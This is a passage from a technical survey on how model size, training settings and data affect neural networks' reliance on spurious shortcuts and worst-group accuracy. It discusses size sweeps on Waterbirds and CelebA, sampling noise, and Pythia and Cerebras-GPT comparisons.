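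Swaps need pictures made of separable layers. For ordinary photographs, Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, identified spurious features, such as water around an otter, in 357 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and ranked the pictures in each of those classes by how strongly these features appeared. They found the features by inspecting a network trained on ImageNet, with people judging which were spurious. The "spurious gap" is the difference in accuracy between pictures near the top and bottom of the ranking.

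All 89 models tested did worse on the pictures with weak spurious features, and CLIP models had the largest gaps. CLIP models had looked unusually robust when researchers measured effective robustness with ImageNet as the only ordinary test, so the two measures rank them in nearly opposite ways. Part of the gap may have a cause other than spurious features, though, because a picture of an otter on land may also be unusual in other ways.

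### Sampling noise and the worst group

Worst-group accuracy is often measured on few pictures. If a model's true accuracy in a group is $p$, its measured accuracy on $n$ pictures has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For a true accuracy of 60% and 125 pictures, this is 4.4 percentage points.

The number of images in each UrbanCars group is unclear. Li and colleagues list 500 images in the test split, which would be about 62 for each of eight equal groups, or 125 if the 500 is per kind of car. But nearly all the UrbanCars scores that Sarridis and colleagues report are multiples of 0.4 points, which fits groups of 250. The table covers all three possibilities for two models whose true accuracy is near 60%.

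| Pictures in the group | Standard error of one score | Difference that passes a 5% significance test | True difference that a study would detect 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | 6.2 points | 17 points | 25 points |
| 125 | 4.4 points | 12 points | 17 points |
| 250 | 3.1 points | 9 points | 12 points |

So a single comparison of a small and a large model could easily miss a real improvement of five points. The table treats the two models' mistakes as independent, but both models label the same pictures. If they disagree on only 20% of 125 pictures, the standard error of the difference falls from 6.2 points to 4.0, and a difference of about 8 points would pass the test. This calculation needs results for individual pictures, which a table of group scores doesn't contain.

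Taking the lowest score also biases the result downward, because that score tends to come from a group that scored below its true accuracy by chance. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 60% in all eight groups, with 125 pictures in each. Its lowest measured score will average about 54%. If another model's true accuracy is 55% in one group and 90% in the rest, its lowest measured score will average 55%, because the same group almost always scores lowest. The first model's true worst-group accuracy is five points higher, but its lowest measured score will usually be no higher than the second model's.

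This bias could affect a larger model that performs more evenly across groups. To avoid it, a researcher can identify the worst group on validation data and then measure that group's accuracy on separate test data. Alternatively, the researcher can choose the group in advance, such as cars whose background and accompanying object both conflict with the label.

The choice between average and worst-group accuracy makes a difference in *Peel, Don't Whack*. When both shortcuts conflicted with the car, the ordinary ResNet-50 scored about 37% on average, but its worst-group accuracy was 20.0%. Both shortcuts conflict in two groups, one for each kind of car, so the network must have done much worse on one kind than the other.

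Randomness in training adds further noise. Across three training runs on UrbanCars, the ordinary ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy had a spread of ±1.3 points, but one method of reducing shortcut reliance scored 60.3 ± 12.5. Results also vary between laboratories. When only the background conflicted with the car, the ordinary ResNet-50 lost 8.3 points in *Peel, Don't Whack* but 15.3 in the experiments of Li and colleagues. Both used the same network design and dataset, so someone comparing a small model's score from one paper with a large model's score from the other could mistake this seven-point difference for an effect of size.

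### A shortcut that hides the effect of size

If a test contains the same shortcut as the training data, small and large models can both score near 100% by using it. Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, found this in theory-of-mind training, which teaches language models to work out what characters in a story know or believe.

They first checked eight datasets for shortcuts. They asked a language model to propose simple rules for guessing the answers, then turned each rule into a program and tested it on held-out questions. A rule counted as a shortcut if it beat guessing, or always giving the most common answer, by at least 20 points. They also measured how well surface features, such as the length of an answer, predicted which answer was correct. Four of the datasets had shortcuts. On one, Hi-ToM, a rule based on where an object was when a certain character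 left the scene answered 95% of questions correctly without any reasoning about beliefs.

They then trained the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, a family of language models, on ExploreToM, which has shortcuts, and OpenToM, where the check found none. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on correct answers, while the reinforcement method has it write out its reasoning and rewards it for a correct final answer.

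| Training data and method | 3 billion | 7 billion | Gain from size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploreToM, before training | 49.5% | 62.0% | +12.5 |
| ExploreToM, supervised | 96.4% | 95.8% | −0.6 |
| ExploreToM, reinforcement with reasoning | 93.2% | 94.3% | +1.1 |
| OpenToM, before training | 40.6% | 46.4% | +5.8 |
| OpenToM, supervised | 77.4% | 83.1% | +5.7 |
| OpenToM, reinforcement with reasoning | 83.0% | 89.1% | +6.1 |

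After training, the larger model's 12.5-point lead on ExploreToM disappeared, but it still led by about six points on OpenToM. Zhong and colleagues suggest that simple rules need little capacity, so extra parameters don't help once both models have learned them.

The ceiling probably explains part of this, since a model at 96% has little room to improve. But the result doesn't depend only on the scale, because supervised training still gives the larger model a gain of 0.36 log-odds on OpenToM and a loss of 0.16 on ExploreToM. The two datasets also differ in their stories and questions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the shortcut. A stricter experiment would remove the shortcut from ExploreToM and train both sizes again.

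Zhong and colleagues also tested the models trained on ExploreToM on Hi-ToM, where the ExploreToM shortcuts might not work. After supervised training, the 3-billion-parameter model fell from 38.5% to 32.5% on Hi-ToM and the 7-billion-parameter model from 43.6% to 34.2%, so the larger model's lead shrank from 5.1 points to 1.7. Both models improved to about 96% on ExploreToM, so those scores alone would not have shown the decline. But Hi-ToM has its own shortcut, so it is not a clean test of reasoning either.

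### Tests built from one generation's failures

Researchers sometimes build a hard test by adversarial filtering, which means running an existing model on many pictures and keeping the ones it gets wrong. ImageNet-A, for example, consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Filtering can find pictures in which a shortcut fails, but it also favours models whose mistakes differ from the filtering model's.

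Here is an invented example with 1,000 photographs, of which the filtering network gets 200 wrong. Those 200 become the new test.

| Network | Mistakes on all 1,000 | Mistakes on the 200 kept | Accuracy on all 1,000 | Accuracy on the new test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering network | 200 | 200 | 80% | 0% |
| Same design and data, new random start | 200 | 140 | 80% | 30% |
| Larger network, same data | 150 | 110 | 85% | 45% |
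| Same size as the filtering network, other data | 200 | 80 | 80% | 60% |

The larger network scores 45 points higher than the filtering network on the new test, but size doesn't explain the whole gain, because a network of the original size scores 30 points higher just by starting from different random weights. The network trained on other data scores 15 points higher than the larger one, although it makes more mistakes on the full set of photographs. It does well on the new test because it learned from other pictures and so makes different mistakes from the filtering network.

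Shi and colleagues left ImageNet-A out of their study because adversarial filtering makes it behave differently in effective-robustness comparisons. The bias can instead favour networks trained on ImageNet, as in CounterAnimal, a set of animal photographs on backgrounds chosen because CLIP models did badly on them.

A test can favour some training data even if nobody filters its examples. Li and colleagues' watermark test targets a shortcut that networks learn from ImageNet's carton pictures. Their ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 recognised 48% of cartons in the ordinary test pictures, none of which had a watermark, against 76% of objects overall. A model trained on a collection without watermarked cartons could pass this test and still rely heavily on some shortcut in its own data. HANS carries less of this risk because its sentence pairs come from templates, not from a particular model's mistakes.

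## Changing model size on one labelled dataset

A size sweep trains networks of several sizes on the same labelled examples, usually by widening the layers or adding more of them. The amount and variety of labelled data then can't explain differences in worst-group accuracy between the networks.

Two well-known size sweeps reached different results, mostly because the networks were trained differently. In 2020, Sagawa and colleagues found that larger models did much worse than small ones on the rarest groups. A year later, Pham and colleagues found that larger networks did no worse and sometimes did better.

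### Larger models that did worse

For CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues widened a small ResNet-10. For Waterbirds, they varied only the last stage of the classifier. A ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, with its weights fixed, turned each photograph into a list of numbers. They multiplied that list by a random matrix with m rows, replaced negative results with zero, and trained one weight for each of the m new features. Model size here is m, which they varied from 1 to 10,000.

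They also changed the training objective. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples. Their reweighted objective divides each example's loss by its group's share of the training set, $\hat p_{g(i)}$:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{\hat p_{g(i)}}\,\ell(w; x_i, y_i).$$

Blond men make up 0.85% of the CelebA training pictures, so reweighting multiplies the loss on each of them by about 117. All four groups then have the same total weight, and a network can't reach a low loss by ignoring the exceptions to the shortcut. Reweighting only works if someone has labelled the shortcut in every training picture.

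| Task and model | Worst-group accuracy, training pictures | Worst-group accuracy, new pictures |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, width 1 | 87.6% | 74.4% |
| CelebA, widths that fit every training picture | 100% | falls below 40% |
| Waterbirds, 90 features | 82.3% | 73.4% |
| Waterbirds, best of the sizes that fit every training picture | 100% | 57.6% |

On both tasks, the highest worst-group accuracy came from a model too small to fit its training set. Worst-group accuracy was far lower beyond the interpolation threshold (the size at which a model first fits every training example), even though average accuracy improved.

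When Sagawa and colleagues repeated the sweeps with ordinary training, model size had little effect on worst-group accuracy, which stayed below 50% on CelebA and around 56% on Waterbirds. So reweighting helped the small models a great deal, but the large ones did about as poorly on the worst group with reweighting as with ordinary training.

### Memorising the exceptions

Reweighting stops working beyond the threshold because almost no loss is left to reweight. Once a model labels every training example correctly and confidently, its loss is so small that it stays close to zero even when multiplied by 117. For a linear classifier that can fit all its data, reweighted and ordinary training end at the same solution, the boundary that stays as far as possible from the nearest training examples.

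That solution also has the smallest weights of all those that fit every example by a fixed margin. A model can fit everything in two ways. It can rely on the shortcut and memorise the exceptions, or rely on the core feature and memorise the examples in which the core feature is misleading. Memorising an example means using its incidental details, such as a patch of noise, to fix its label without affecting any other prediction. Each memorised example adds to the size of the weights, so training favours whichever way needs less memorising. Sagawa and colleagues proved bounds for a simplified linear model:

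$$\|w_{\text{shortcut}}\|^2 \le \gamma_1^2 + \gamma_2\,\frac{n_{\min}}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \|w_{\text{core}}\|^2 \ge \gamma_3\,\frac{n}{\sigma^2}.$$

Here $n_{\min}$ is the number of exceptions, $n$ is the number of training examples, $\sigma^2$ is the strength of the incidental noise and the γs are constants. The cost of using the shortcut grows with the number of exceptions, while the cost of using the core feature grows with the total number of training examples.

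The proof covers an extreme case, with at least 2,000 ordinary examples for every exception, whereas Waterbirds has about 19. The evidence for milder cases comes from simulations with 3,000 examples, in which the shortcut agreed with the label 90% of the time. The best small model had a worst-group accuracy of 71.5%, while the largest models levelled off at about 45%.

The simulated data are simple enough that the amount of memorisation can be calculated by hand. The core feature consists of 100 noisy measurements, and their average points to the wrong label for about 16% of examples. The shortcut is much less noisy, and its measurements almost never indicate the wrong shortcut value.

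| Simulated data | Examples to memorise when using the shortcut | Examples to memorise when using the core feature |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut agrees with 90% of labels, little noise | 300 | 476 |
| Shortcut agrees with 50% of labels, little noise | 1,500 | 476 |
| Shortcut agrees with 90% of labels, as noisy as the core feature | 681 | 476 |

The shortcut has the lower count only in the top row. The simulations broadly match this. When the groups were balanced, large models had better worst-group accuracy than small ones, and when the shortcut was noisy enough, larger size did no harm. The count is rough, though, because it predicts a switch when the shortcut has about half the variance of the core feature, whereas in the simulations the switch came at about equal variance. When Sagawa and colleagues replaced the shortcut with uninformative noise, the harm from size disappeared, which is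 good evidence that the shortcut caused it.

The account assumes that models prefer the shortcut because it is less noisy. They might also prefer it because it is simpler. For example, a patch of blue is easier to detect than the shape of a beak. Sagawa and colleagues left that case for later work.

### Discarding most of the training set

If large models use the shortcut because exceptions are easy to memorise, removing ordinary examples should help. Sagawa and colleagues therefore cut every group to the size of the smallest, which left 3.4% of the CelebA pictures and 4.6% of the Waterbirds pictures, and trained on the remaining pictures with the ordinary objective. Worst-group accuracy then rose with model size on both tasks. On CelebA, a large network trained on the reduced set had a worst-group accuracy of 84.9% and an average accuracy of 88.9%. The best small network, trained with reweighting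 on all the pictures, had almost the same average accuracy (88.7%) but a worst-group accuracy of 74.4%.

Discarding pictures also raised the number of weights per remaining picture about thirtyfold, yet a large network with spare capacity did well once the shortcut no longer predicted the label. If a high number of weights per example were harmful in itself, the results should have got worse. The mix of examples must therefore matter too.

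### Larger networks that did no harm

Pham and colleagues studied the case where nobody has labelled the groups, so they used ordinary training throughout. They varied the depth and width of ResNets, the depth of VGG networks and the width of MobileNets on Waterbirds, the CelebA blond-hair task and a second CelebA task (spotting lipstick, with earrings as the shortcut). They also varied the depth and width of BERT, a language model, on MultiNLI. They started the ResNets and BERT models from either random or pretrained weights.

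When these networks were trained from random weights, size made almost no difference on any task. When they started from pretrained weights, worst-group accuracy rose steadily with size on Waterbirds and MultiNLI but hardly changed on CelebA. On Waterbirds, a pretrained ResNet152 had about 18% less worst-group error than a ResNet18, which is roughly a fifth of its size. The paper does not make clear whether the 18% is a proportion or percentage points.

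Pham and colleagues also reran the 2020 sweeps with ordinary training. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose as they added features on top of the fixed ResNet-18, then stayed around 50% beyond about 1,000 features. On the blond-hair task, worst-group accuracy rose slightly with the width of the ResNet-10 and levelled off at a similar value.

The table puts the two sets of sweeps together.

| Training | What grows | Starting weights | Worst-group accuracy as size increases |
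|---|---|---|---|
| Groups reweighted | Network width (CelebA) | Random | Falls |
| Groups reweighted | Features on top of a fixed network (Waterbirds) | Fixed part pretrained | Rises, then falls |
| Groups cut to equal size | Either of these | As above | Rises |
| Ordinary | Either of these | As above | Low at every size in 2020; an early rise, then level at about 50%, in the 2021 rerun |
| Ordinary | Whole networks, deeper or wider | Random | Flat |
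| Ordinary | Whole networks, deeper or wider | Pretrained | Rises on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, flat on CelebA |

Both studies found that model size had little effect on worst-group accuracy under ordinary training from random weights. Sagawa and colleagues saw harm only with reweighting, which Pham and colleagues did not use. In Pham and colleagues' sweeps, accuracy kept rising up to the largest sizes only when the pretrained part of the network grew, which it never did in Sagawa and colleagues' 2020 experiments. The 2020 sweeps began with models too small to fit the training data, while Pham and colleagues trained their standard networks until average training accuracy was at or near 100%. If those networks were all past the interpolation threshold, the sweeps could not have detected a drop in worst-group accuracy at the threshold.

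Pham and colleagues' advice to use larger pretrained models when group labels are missing follows from their results, but scores also vary between laboratories. They reported 39.5% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with ordinary training, whereas a ResNet50 reached 60.0% in the 2019 experiments. Differences between the two laboratories' networks and training settings therefore changed the score by more than the move from ResNet18 to ResNet152 did.

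### Balancing the classes

Waterbirds has 3.3 landbirds for every waterbird, and CelebA has 5.7 dark-haired people for every blond one. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) tested whether correcting this class imbalance changes the effect of model size. Balancing the classes requires only class labels, so it can be done when the groups are unknown, and it leaves the shortcut in place within each class.

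One study fine-tuned six sizes of ConvNeXt-V2, an image network pretrained on ImageNet, with 3.4 million to 101 million parameters, and five sizes of BERT. It used Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments. In CivilComments, the task is to spot toxic online comments, and the shortcut is whether a comment mentions a group such as women or Muslims. Without balancing, or with the wrong kind, worst-group accuracy stayed flat or fell as model size increased, with the worst results on CivilComments. With a suitable balancing method, larger models did better, by up to 12 points among models that fit all their training examples and up to 40 points among those that didn't.

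The best method depended on which class contained the rare group. Cutting the larger class down to the size of the smaller one keeps every blond man in CelebA and raises their share of the training set from 0.85% to about 2.9%. On Waterbirds, it discards more than two thirds of the landbirds, including some of the few photographed on water, and worst-group accuracy suffers. Upsampling, which draws the smaller class more often, helped early in training on CelebA and CivilComments, but accuracy then collapsed, probably because the network saw the few exceptions in the smaller class so often that it memorised them. LaBonte and colleagues also combined the two methods by discarding some of the larger class and upsampling the smaller one. This gave the best worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds (81.1%) and CivilComments (77.6%).

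They then repeated Pham and colleagues' ResNet sweeps with balanced classes. On Waterbirds, the benefit of using a larger model became much greater. On CelebA, balancing raised accuracy at every size but didn't change the trend, although ConvNeXt-V2 networks did improve with size on the same task.

LaBonte and colleagues judged which methods were "suitable" partly after the fact, since they chose each one by its worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels. However, choosing by worst-class accuracy, which needs no group labels, picked the same method on all three imbalanced tasks. The harm reported in 2020 came from the reweighted objective, and the ordinary sweeps in that paper were flat, but LaBonte and colleagues attribute the harm to ordinary training on unbalanced classes. This mistake makes the disagreement look wider than it is.

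### Parameters per example

Whether a model counts as large depends on how much data it has to fit. A linear model with m adjustable weights can generally match any n target values exactly once m reaches n, because it then has at least as many unknowns as equations. With fewer weights, it can only fit the exceptions by using patterns that also affect other examples. The best Waterbirds model in the 2020 sweep had 90 weights for 4,795 pictures, or one for every 53. The largest had 10,000 weights, or about two per picture. On CelebA's 162,770 pictures, 10,000 weights would be only one for every 16.

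Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, worked out what happens far beyond the threshold. In their model an input has a core part x and a spurious part y, and the target g depends only on x. To measure shortcut reliance they replace the core part with an unrelated one, $\tilde x$, and ask whether the prediction $f$ still follows the original target:

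$$\mathcal{C} = \operatorname{Cov}\big(f(\tilde x, y),\, g\big).$$

For images, they put a truck in front of a boat's background and check whether the output still leans towards "boat". If the model ignores the background, the covariance is zero.

Linear regression with more examples than weights doesn't rely on the shortcut, on average. Adding a ridge penalty, which is λ times the sum of the squared weights, can make it do so. Suppose the shortcut nearly copies the core feature. A weight of 1 on the core feature alone gives a penalty of λ. Weights of 0.5 on each feature give nearly the same predictions, but a penalty of only λ(0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5λ. The penalty therefore moves some of the weight to the shortcut.

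They then studied a random-features model like the one in the 2020 Waterbirds sweep, with p parameters and far fewer training examples. It makes almost the same predictions as linear regression with a ridge penalty of

$$\tilde\lambda = \frac{2d}{n}\cdot\frac{\tilde\mu^2}{\mu_1^2} + \frac{2d}{\mu_1^2\,p}\,\lambda.$$

Here 2d is the number of input values, n is the number of examples, λ is the penalty that the researcher sets, and the μs describe the network's nonlinear function (the ratio $\tilde\mu^2/\mu_1^2$ is zero for a straight line). Even if λ is zero, the first term remains as a built-in penalty, so a very large model still relies on the shortcut. That term contains n but not p, so once p is far larger than n, adding parameters hardly changes shortcut reliance, but doubling the number of examples halves the built-in penalty. In the paper's test with 2,000 examples, a common nonlinear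 function gave a built-in penalty of about 0.05 and clear reliance on the shortcut, while a nearly linear function gave about 0.005 and almost no reliance.

This fits the levelling-off in the 2020 simulations, though those used a different objective. The proof requires p to grow faster than n, so it leaves out the region around the threshold and does not explain the fall before the levelling-off. The random features also stay fixed during training, unlike those of a real network. The result supports measuring size relative to the number of examples, but it doesn't show at what ratio the harm begins.

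A small set of experiments varied both model size and the share of examples that break the shortcut. In *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them*, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2023) trained small networks of different widths and depths on artificial points in a plane. Each point had two labels, A and B, which usually went together, so a network could predict A from traces of B. Sreekumar and Boddeti broke this link in a varying number of training points by setting B independently of A.

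When the true boundary for A was a straight line, even ordinary training avoided the shortcut until about 99% of the points followed it. When the boundary was exact but complicated, larger networks relied on the shortcut less than smaller ones. When the regions for the two values of A overlapped, so that no boundary could separate them perfectly, larger networks relied on it more, especially if few points broke the shortcut. In both harder cases, having more points that broke the shortcut made the networks more robust.

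This suggests another way to reconcile the conflicting results on model size. Extra capacity helps when the core feature is complicated but reliable, because a small network can't learn that feature and relies on the shortcut instead. When the core feature is noisy, extra capacity lets the network memorise the exceptions to the shortcut, as in the 2020 simulations. Real datasets may contain both complexity and noise. In Waterbirds, for example, bird species are hard but possible to tell apart, and some labels are wrong in ways that no bird feature can predict. The evidence is weak because it comes from a workshop paper that tested tiny networks on synthetic data.

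### Training settings that change with size

A size sweep holds the labelled data fixed, but the experimenter must also choose how to set the learning rate, the weight penalty and the stopping time at each size. Using the same values throughout may not be neutral, because a value that suits a small network may be wrong for a large one. Sagawa and colleagues trained every width on CelebA with one learning rate, and Pham and colleagues used one group of settings for each series of networks.

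*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) varied the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step, while keeping each network's size fixed. Higher rates reduced shortcut reliance on artificial datasets and on CelebA and Waterbirds, up to the rate at which training broke down. The networks ranged from small fully connected ones to a Swin Transformer, a modern image network. On a ResNet18, changing the learning rate improved robustness, compressibility and use of the core feature together at least as well as changing batch size, momentum or weight penalties, or using two specialised training methods. The main charts rescale each measure to its own range, so they show the direction of the effect more clearly than its size.

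Barsbey and colleagues' explanation is that high learning rates make a network confident early, while it still relies on the shortcut. Suppose 2.5% of the examples in a two-class task break the shortcut, and the network's score favours the shortcut's answer by a margin of 2. The loss is 0.13 on each ordinary example and 2.13 on each exception, so the exceptions contribute 30% of the loss. If larger weights triple the margin to 6, the losses become 0.0025 and 6.0, and the exceptions contribute 98%. The next updates then mostly push against the shortcut. This works like the reweighting in the 2020 experiments, except that it happens automatically and while the network is still getting the exceptions wrong. Across datasets, the exceptions' peak share of the loss during training correlated strongly with final accuracy on data without the shortcut.

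The same learning rate can have a different effect in a wider network. If a unit adds up 100 inputs, each of size about 1, and the optimiser moves every weight by 0.001 in the direction that raises the total, the total rises by 0.1. In a layer ten times as wide, the unit adds up 1,000 inputs, and the same step raises the total by 1. Greg Yang and colleagues developed maximal update parametrisation, which corrects for this by adjusting each layer's starting weights and learning rate as width changes. For an optimiser such as Adam, which moves every weight by a similar amount, it makes the learning rate of the hidden layers inversely proportional to width. In the example, dividing the learning rate by ten brings the change back to 0.1.

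A width sweep under this scheme would keep the size of each update roughly constant, so differences in shortcut reliance would be less likely to come from the learning rate. The scheme would not correct for depth, penalties or stopping time, and the learning rate that gives the lowest shortcut reliance could still vary with width. A sweep could account for that variation by trying several learning rates at each width and reporting all the results.

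Weight penalties have a similar problem. In Bombari and Mondelli's formula, the penalty λ set by the researcher is divided by the number of parameters p, so the same λ gives a tenth of the effective penalty in a model with ten times the parameters. To keep the effect the same, λ would have to grow with p. The formula is for their random-features model, and real networks may scale differently.

In the 2020 experiments with reweighting, a strong penalty improved the worst-group accuracy of large models by stopping them from fitting every exception. With that penalty, larger models did better than smaller ones on Waterbirds over the sizes tested. A small network still did best on CelebA, but the learning rate also changed in that comparison, from 0.01 with the weak penalty to 0.0001 with the strong one, because higher rates were unstable.

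In Bombari and Mondelli's analysis, by contrast, a stronger penalty at first increases shortcut reliance. The two results are compatible because the objectives differ. In a reweighted objective, the exceptions keep their influence only while the model still gets some of them wrong, and the penalty prevents the model from fitting them all. In ordinary training the exceptions never have much influence, and in the 2020 experiments a strong penalty did not improve performance on the worst group and sometimes reduced it.

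The choice of stopping time can favour either large or small networks. Suppose a large network fits the training set after 10 passes and a small one after 40, and both stop after 50. The large network then trains for 40 passes after fitting the data, and the small one for 10. If worst-group accuracy falls with longer training, as it did for upsampled CelebA, the large network looks worse because of the schedule. Stopping each network at the same training accuracy removes this difference but gives the networks different numbers of passes. Stopping each at its best worst-group validation accuracy is fairer to each size, but it needs group labels.

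### Pretrained weights and other people's data

A pretrained network has already learned from data outside the labelled set. ImageNet's standard training set has 1,281,167 pictures, or about 267 for each one in Waterbirds. Both datasets stay fixed in a sweep of pretrained networks, but a larger network may learn more from ImageNet before it trains on Waterbirds.

The random-start sweeps remove this contribution, and in Pham and colleagues' experiments the gain from size then almost disappeared. Their ResNet comparison is imperfect because the learning rate on Waterbirds also differed, at 0.0005 for pretrained networks and 0.01 for randomly initialised ones. Their BERT comparison on MultiNLI used the same learning rate and number of epochs for pretrained and randomly initialised models, and again only the pretrained models improved with size.

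In their ResNet sweeps, LaBonte and colleagues fine-tuned whole networks, but they also tried freezing the pretrained layers and training only the last one, which has at most a few thousand weights. With balanced classes, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds still improved as the networks grew. Extra capacity to fit Waterbirds pictures can't explain much of that improvement, since the frozen layers never trained on them. The larger networks must have had more useful features from pretraining. The 2020 Waterbirds sweep used the same pretrained ResNet-18 at every size, and under ordinary training, up to 10,000 weights on top of it still left worst-group accuracy low. In Pham and colleagues' rerun, the extra weights helped only up to about 1,000 features.

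Better features from ImageNet are in one sense an effect of parameters, since a smaller network pretrained on the same images learned less from them. But the effect also depends on what the pretraining data contain. ImageNet includes many kinds of bird, which may be why Pham and colleagues' pretrained networks improved with size on Waterbirds but not on hair colour or lipstick. Measuring how much of the gain comes from the extra parameters and how much from the pretraining images would require networks of the same sizes pretrained on different collections.

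## Language models of several sizes trained on one corpus

Comparing pretrained models of different sizes is fair only if they all trained on the same text. The eight Pythia models, which have 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the Pile, a public collection of English text from 22 sources. Each model trained for 143,000 steps of about 2.1 million tokens, or 299.9 billion tokens in all. The Pile has 334 billion tokens, so no model finished a full pass. Biderman and colleagues also trained a second copy of each size on a version of the Pile without near-duplicates. That version has 207 billion tokens, so these models made about one and a half passes.

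In many other families, larger models are trained on more text. For *Cerebras-GPT*, Dey, Gosal and colleagues (2023) trained seven models on the Pile, with 111 million to 13 billion parameters. Following Hoffmann and colleagues, they used about 20 training tokens per parameter, so the smallest model trained on 2.2 billion tokens and the largest on 257 billion. They tested both families on the Pile's held-out text and on seven common-sense reasoning tasks.

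| Model | Training tokens | Loss on held-out text | Average accuracy on seven tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 300 billion | 1.720 | 51.3% |
| Pythia, 12 billion | 300 billion | 1.582 | 56.2% |
| Cerebras-GPT, 2.7 billion | 53 billion | 1.834 | 46.2% |
| Cerebras-GPT, 13 billion | 257 billion | 1.572 | 57.0% |

Cerebras-GPT gained 10.8 points of accuracy between these two sizes and Pythia gained 4.9. The step in size is slightly larger for Cerebras-GPT, but its gain per tenfold increase in parameters is still about twice as big, probably because the larger Cerebras-GPT model trained on almost five times as much text as the smaller one. Someone who had only the Cerebras-GPT scores would credit all 10.8 points to size. Comparing the families doesn't separate the effects of size and training data exactly, because they also differ in architecture, vocabulary and batch size. These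 scores measure ordinary accuracy rather than shortcut reliance, but a shortcut test would mix the effects of size and data in the same way.

### What Pythia leaves unequal

Pythia compares models of different sizes trained on the same data for the same number of passes, which addresses only one of the four questions about the effect of size. Because the amount of text is fixed, training compute grows in proportion to parameter count, and the largest model used about 170 times as much compute as the smallest.

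The models also differ in how far they are from having enough training text. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula gives a rough estimate of this shortfall by splitting the avoidable loss into a part due to limited model size and a part due to limited text.

| Pythia model | Tokens per parameter | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited text | Share of the avoidable loss due to text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
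| 70 million | about 4,300 | 0.87 | 0.25 | 22% |
| 410 million | about 730 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 34% |
| 2.8 billion | about 110 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 12 billion | about 25 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 62% |

The shares are approximate because the formula comes from other text and underestimates Pythia's gain between 2.8 and 12 billion parameters (0.10, against a measured 0.14). *Learning is Forgetting* (2026), which tracks how models compress information during training, also suggests caution, because it finds that the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia looks undertrained while the 1.4-billion one follows the expected course.

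The text term in the formula is the same at every size, so it cancels in comparisons between Pythia models, but the text's effect on shortcut reliance may not fully cancel. If models learn shortcuts first and stop using them later, the largest Pythia models finished training at an earlier stage of that process than the small ones, so comparing them would understate the benefit of size.

Some training settings also differ with model size. In Pythia, the highest learning rate falls from 0.001 for the 70-million-parameter model to 0.00012 for the two largest. Dey and colleagues avoided this in a second set of five Cerebras-GPT models, from 111 million to 2.7 billion parameters, by using maximal update parametrisation, which let a single learning rate work for all of them. All Pythia models use the same batch size, which is four to eight times what is usual for models under a billion parameters,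 but Biderman and colleagues saw no problems with convergence.

The 1-billion-parameter model is hard to compare with the others by size alone. It has 16 layers, while the 410-million and 1.4-billion models have 24. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) leaves it out, explaining that it is the only one trained in a different number format, after a sudden jump in loss during an earlier attempt.

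Model size can be counted with or without embeddings, the tables that convert tokens to numbers and back. The smallest model, with 70 million parameters, has only 18.9 million outside its embeddings. The largest model is about 170 times its size if embeddings count and about 600 times if they don't. Biderman and colleagues recommend leaving them out. The choice changes the slope of a trend fitted against parameter count but not the order of the models.

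### Noise between training runs

The main Pythia family has one training run per size, so a difference between two sizes might be no larger than the difference between two runs of one size. To measure this noise, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, nine more times each in *PolyPythias*. Including the original runs, there are 50 models, ten per size. Each new run started from different random weights and packed the documents into training sequences in a different order.

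On tasks where the models did better than guessing, larger models consistently beat smaller ones, and accuracy varied little between runs. Two of the 50 runs were outliers, both at 410 million parameters, and in both the loss had jumped during training.

The individual answers were much less stable. Cohen's kappa measures how often two models agree beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

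where $p_o$ is the observed share of questions on which they agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Runs of the same size ended with a kappa of about 0.5. If chance agreement on a four-option test is 25%, they gave the same answer to about 62% of questions and different answers to the other 38%. Their mistakes balanced out in the average, but a worst-group score may rest on a few dozen examples, so there is less room for mistakes to balance.

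Scores on the gender-bias benchmarks varied a good deal between runs, and van der Wal and colleagues attribute this to the benchmarks, some of which are small or contain poor questions. Whatever the cause, one run per size is weak evidence about how stereotypes change with size. Using ten runs per size instead of one cuts the standard error of the difference between two average scores by more than two thirds. These noise estimates don't directly apply to the larger Pythia models, because the repeated runs stop at 410 million parameters.

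In these runs, accuracy fell between about 10,000 and 100,000 steps at every size except 410 million parameters, and it fell most in the smallest models. The advantage of larger models is therefore greater at the final step than at step 10,000. Researchers can check how the stopping point affects comparisons in Pythia because Biderman and colleagues saved 154 checkpoints of each model.

### Copying words from the context

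A language model tends to raise the probability of a word that has just appeared. This usually helps in ordinary text, because words recur, but it works like a shortcut when the earlier word is irrelevant to the answer. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, measured this tendency in seven Cerebras-GPT models and in Pythia models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters.

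They put a sentence or word before a factual prompt, such as "The capital of Germany is", and measured how much it raised the model's raw score for a wrong answer that appeared in the added text. They fitted the rise as a power of parameter count, $E(N) = aN^b$. A negative $b$ means the rise is smaller in larger models.

| Text before the question | Example | $b$, Cerebras-GPT | $b$, Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
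| False statement | The capital of Germany is Munich | −0.33 | −0.26 |
| Related true statement | The Eiffel Tower is in Paris | −0.135 | −0.09 |
| Unrelated sentence | The water is warm | +0.09 | +0.08 |
| Random word | Calculator | +0.22 | +0.16 |

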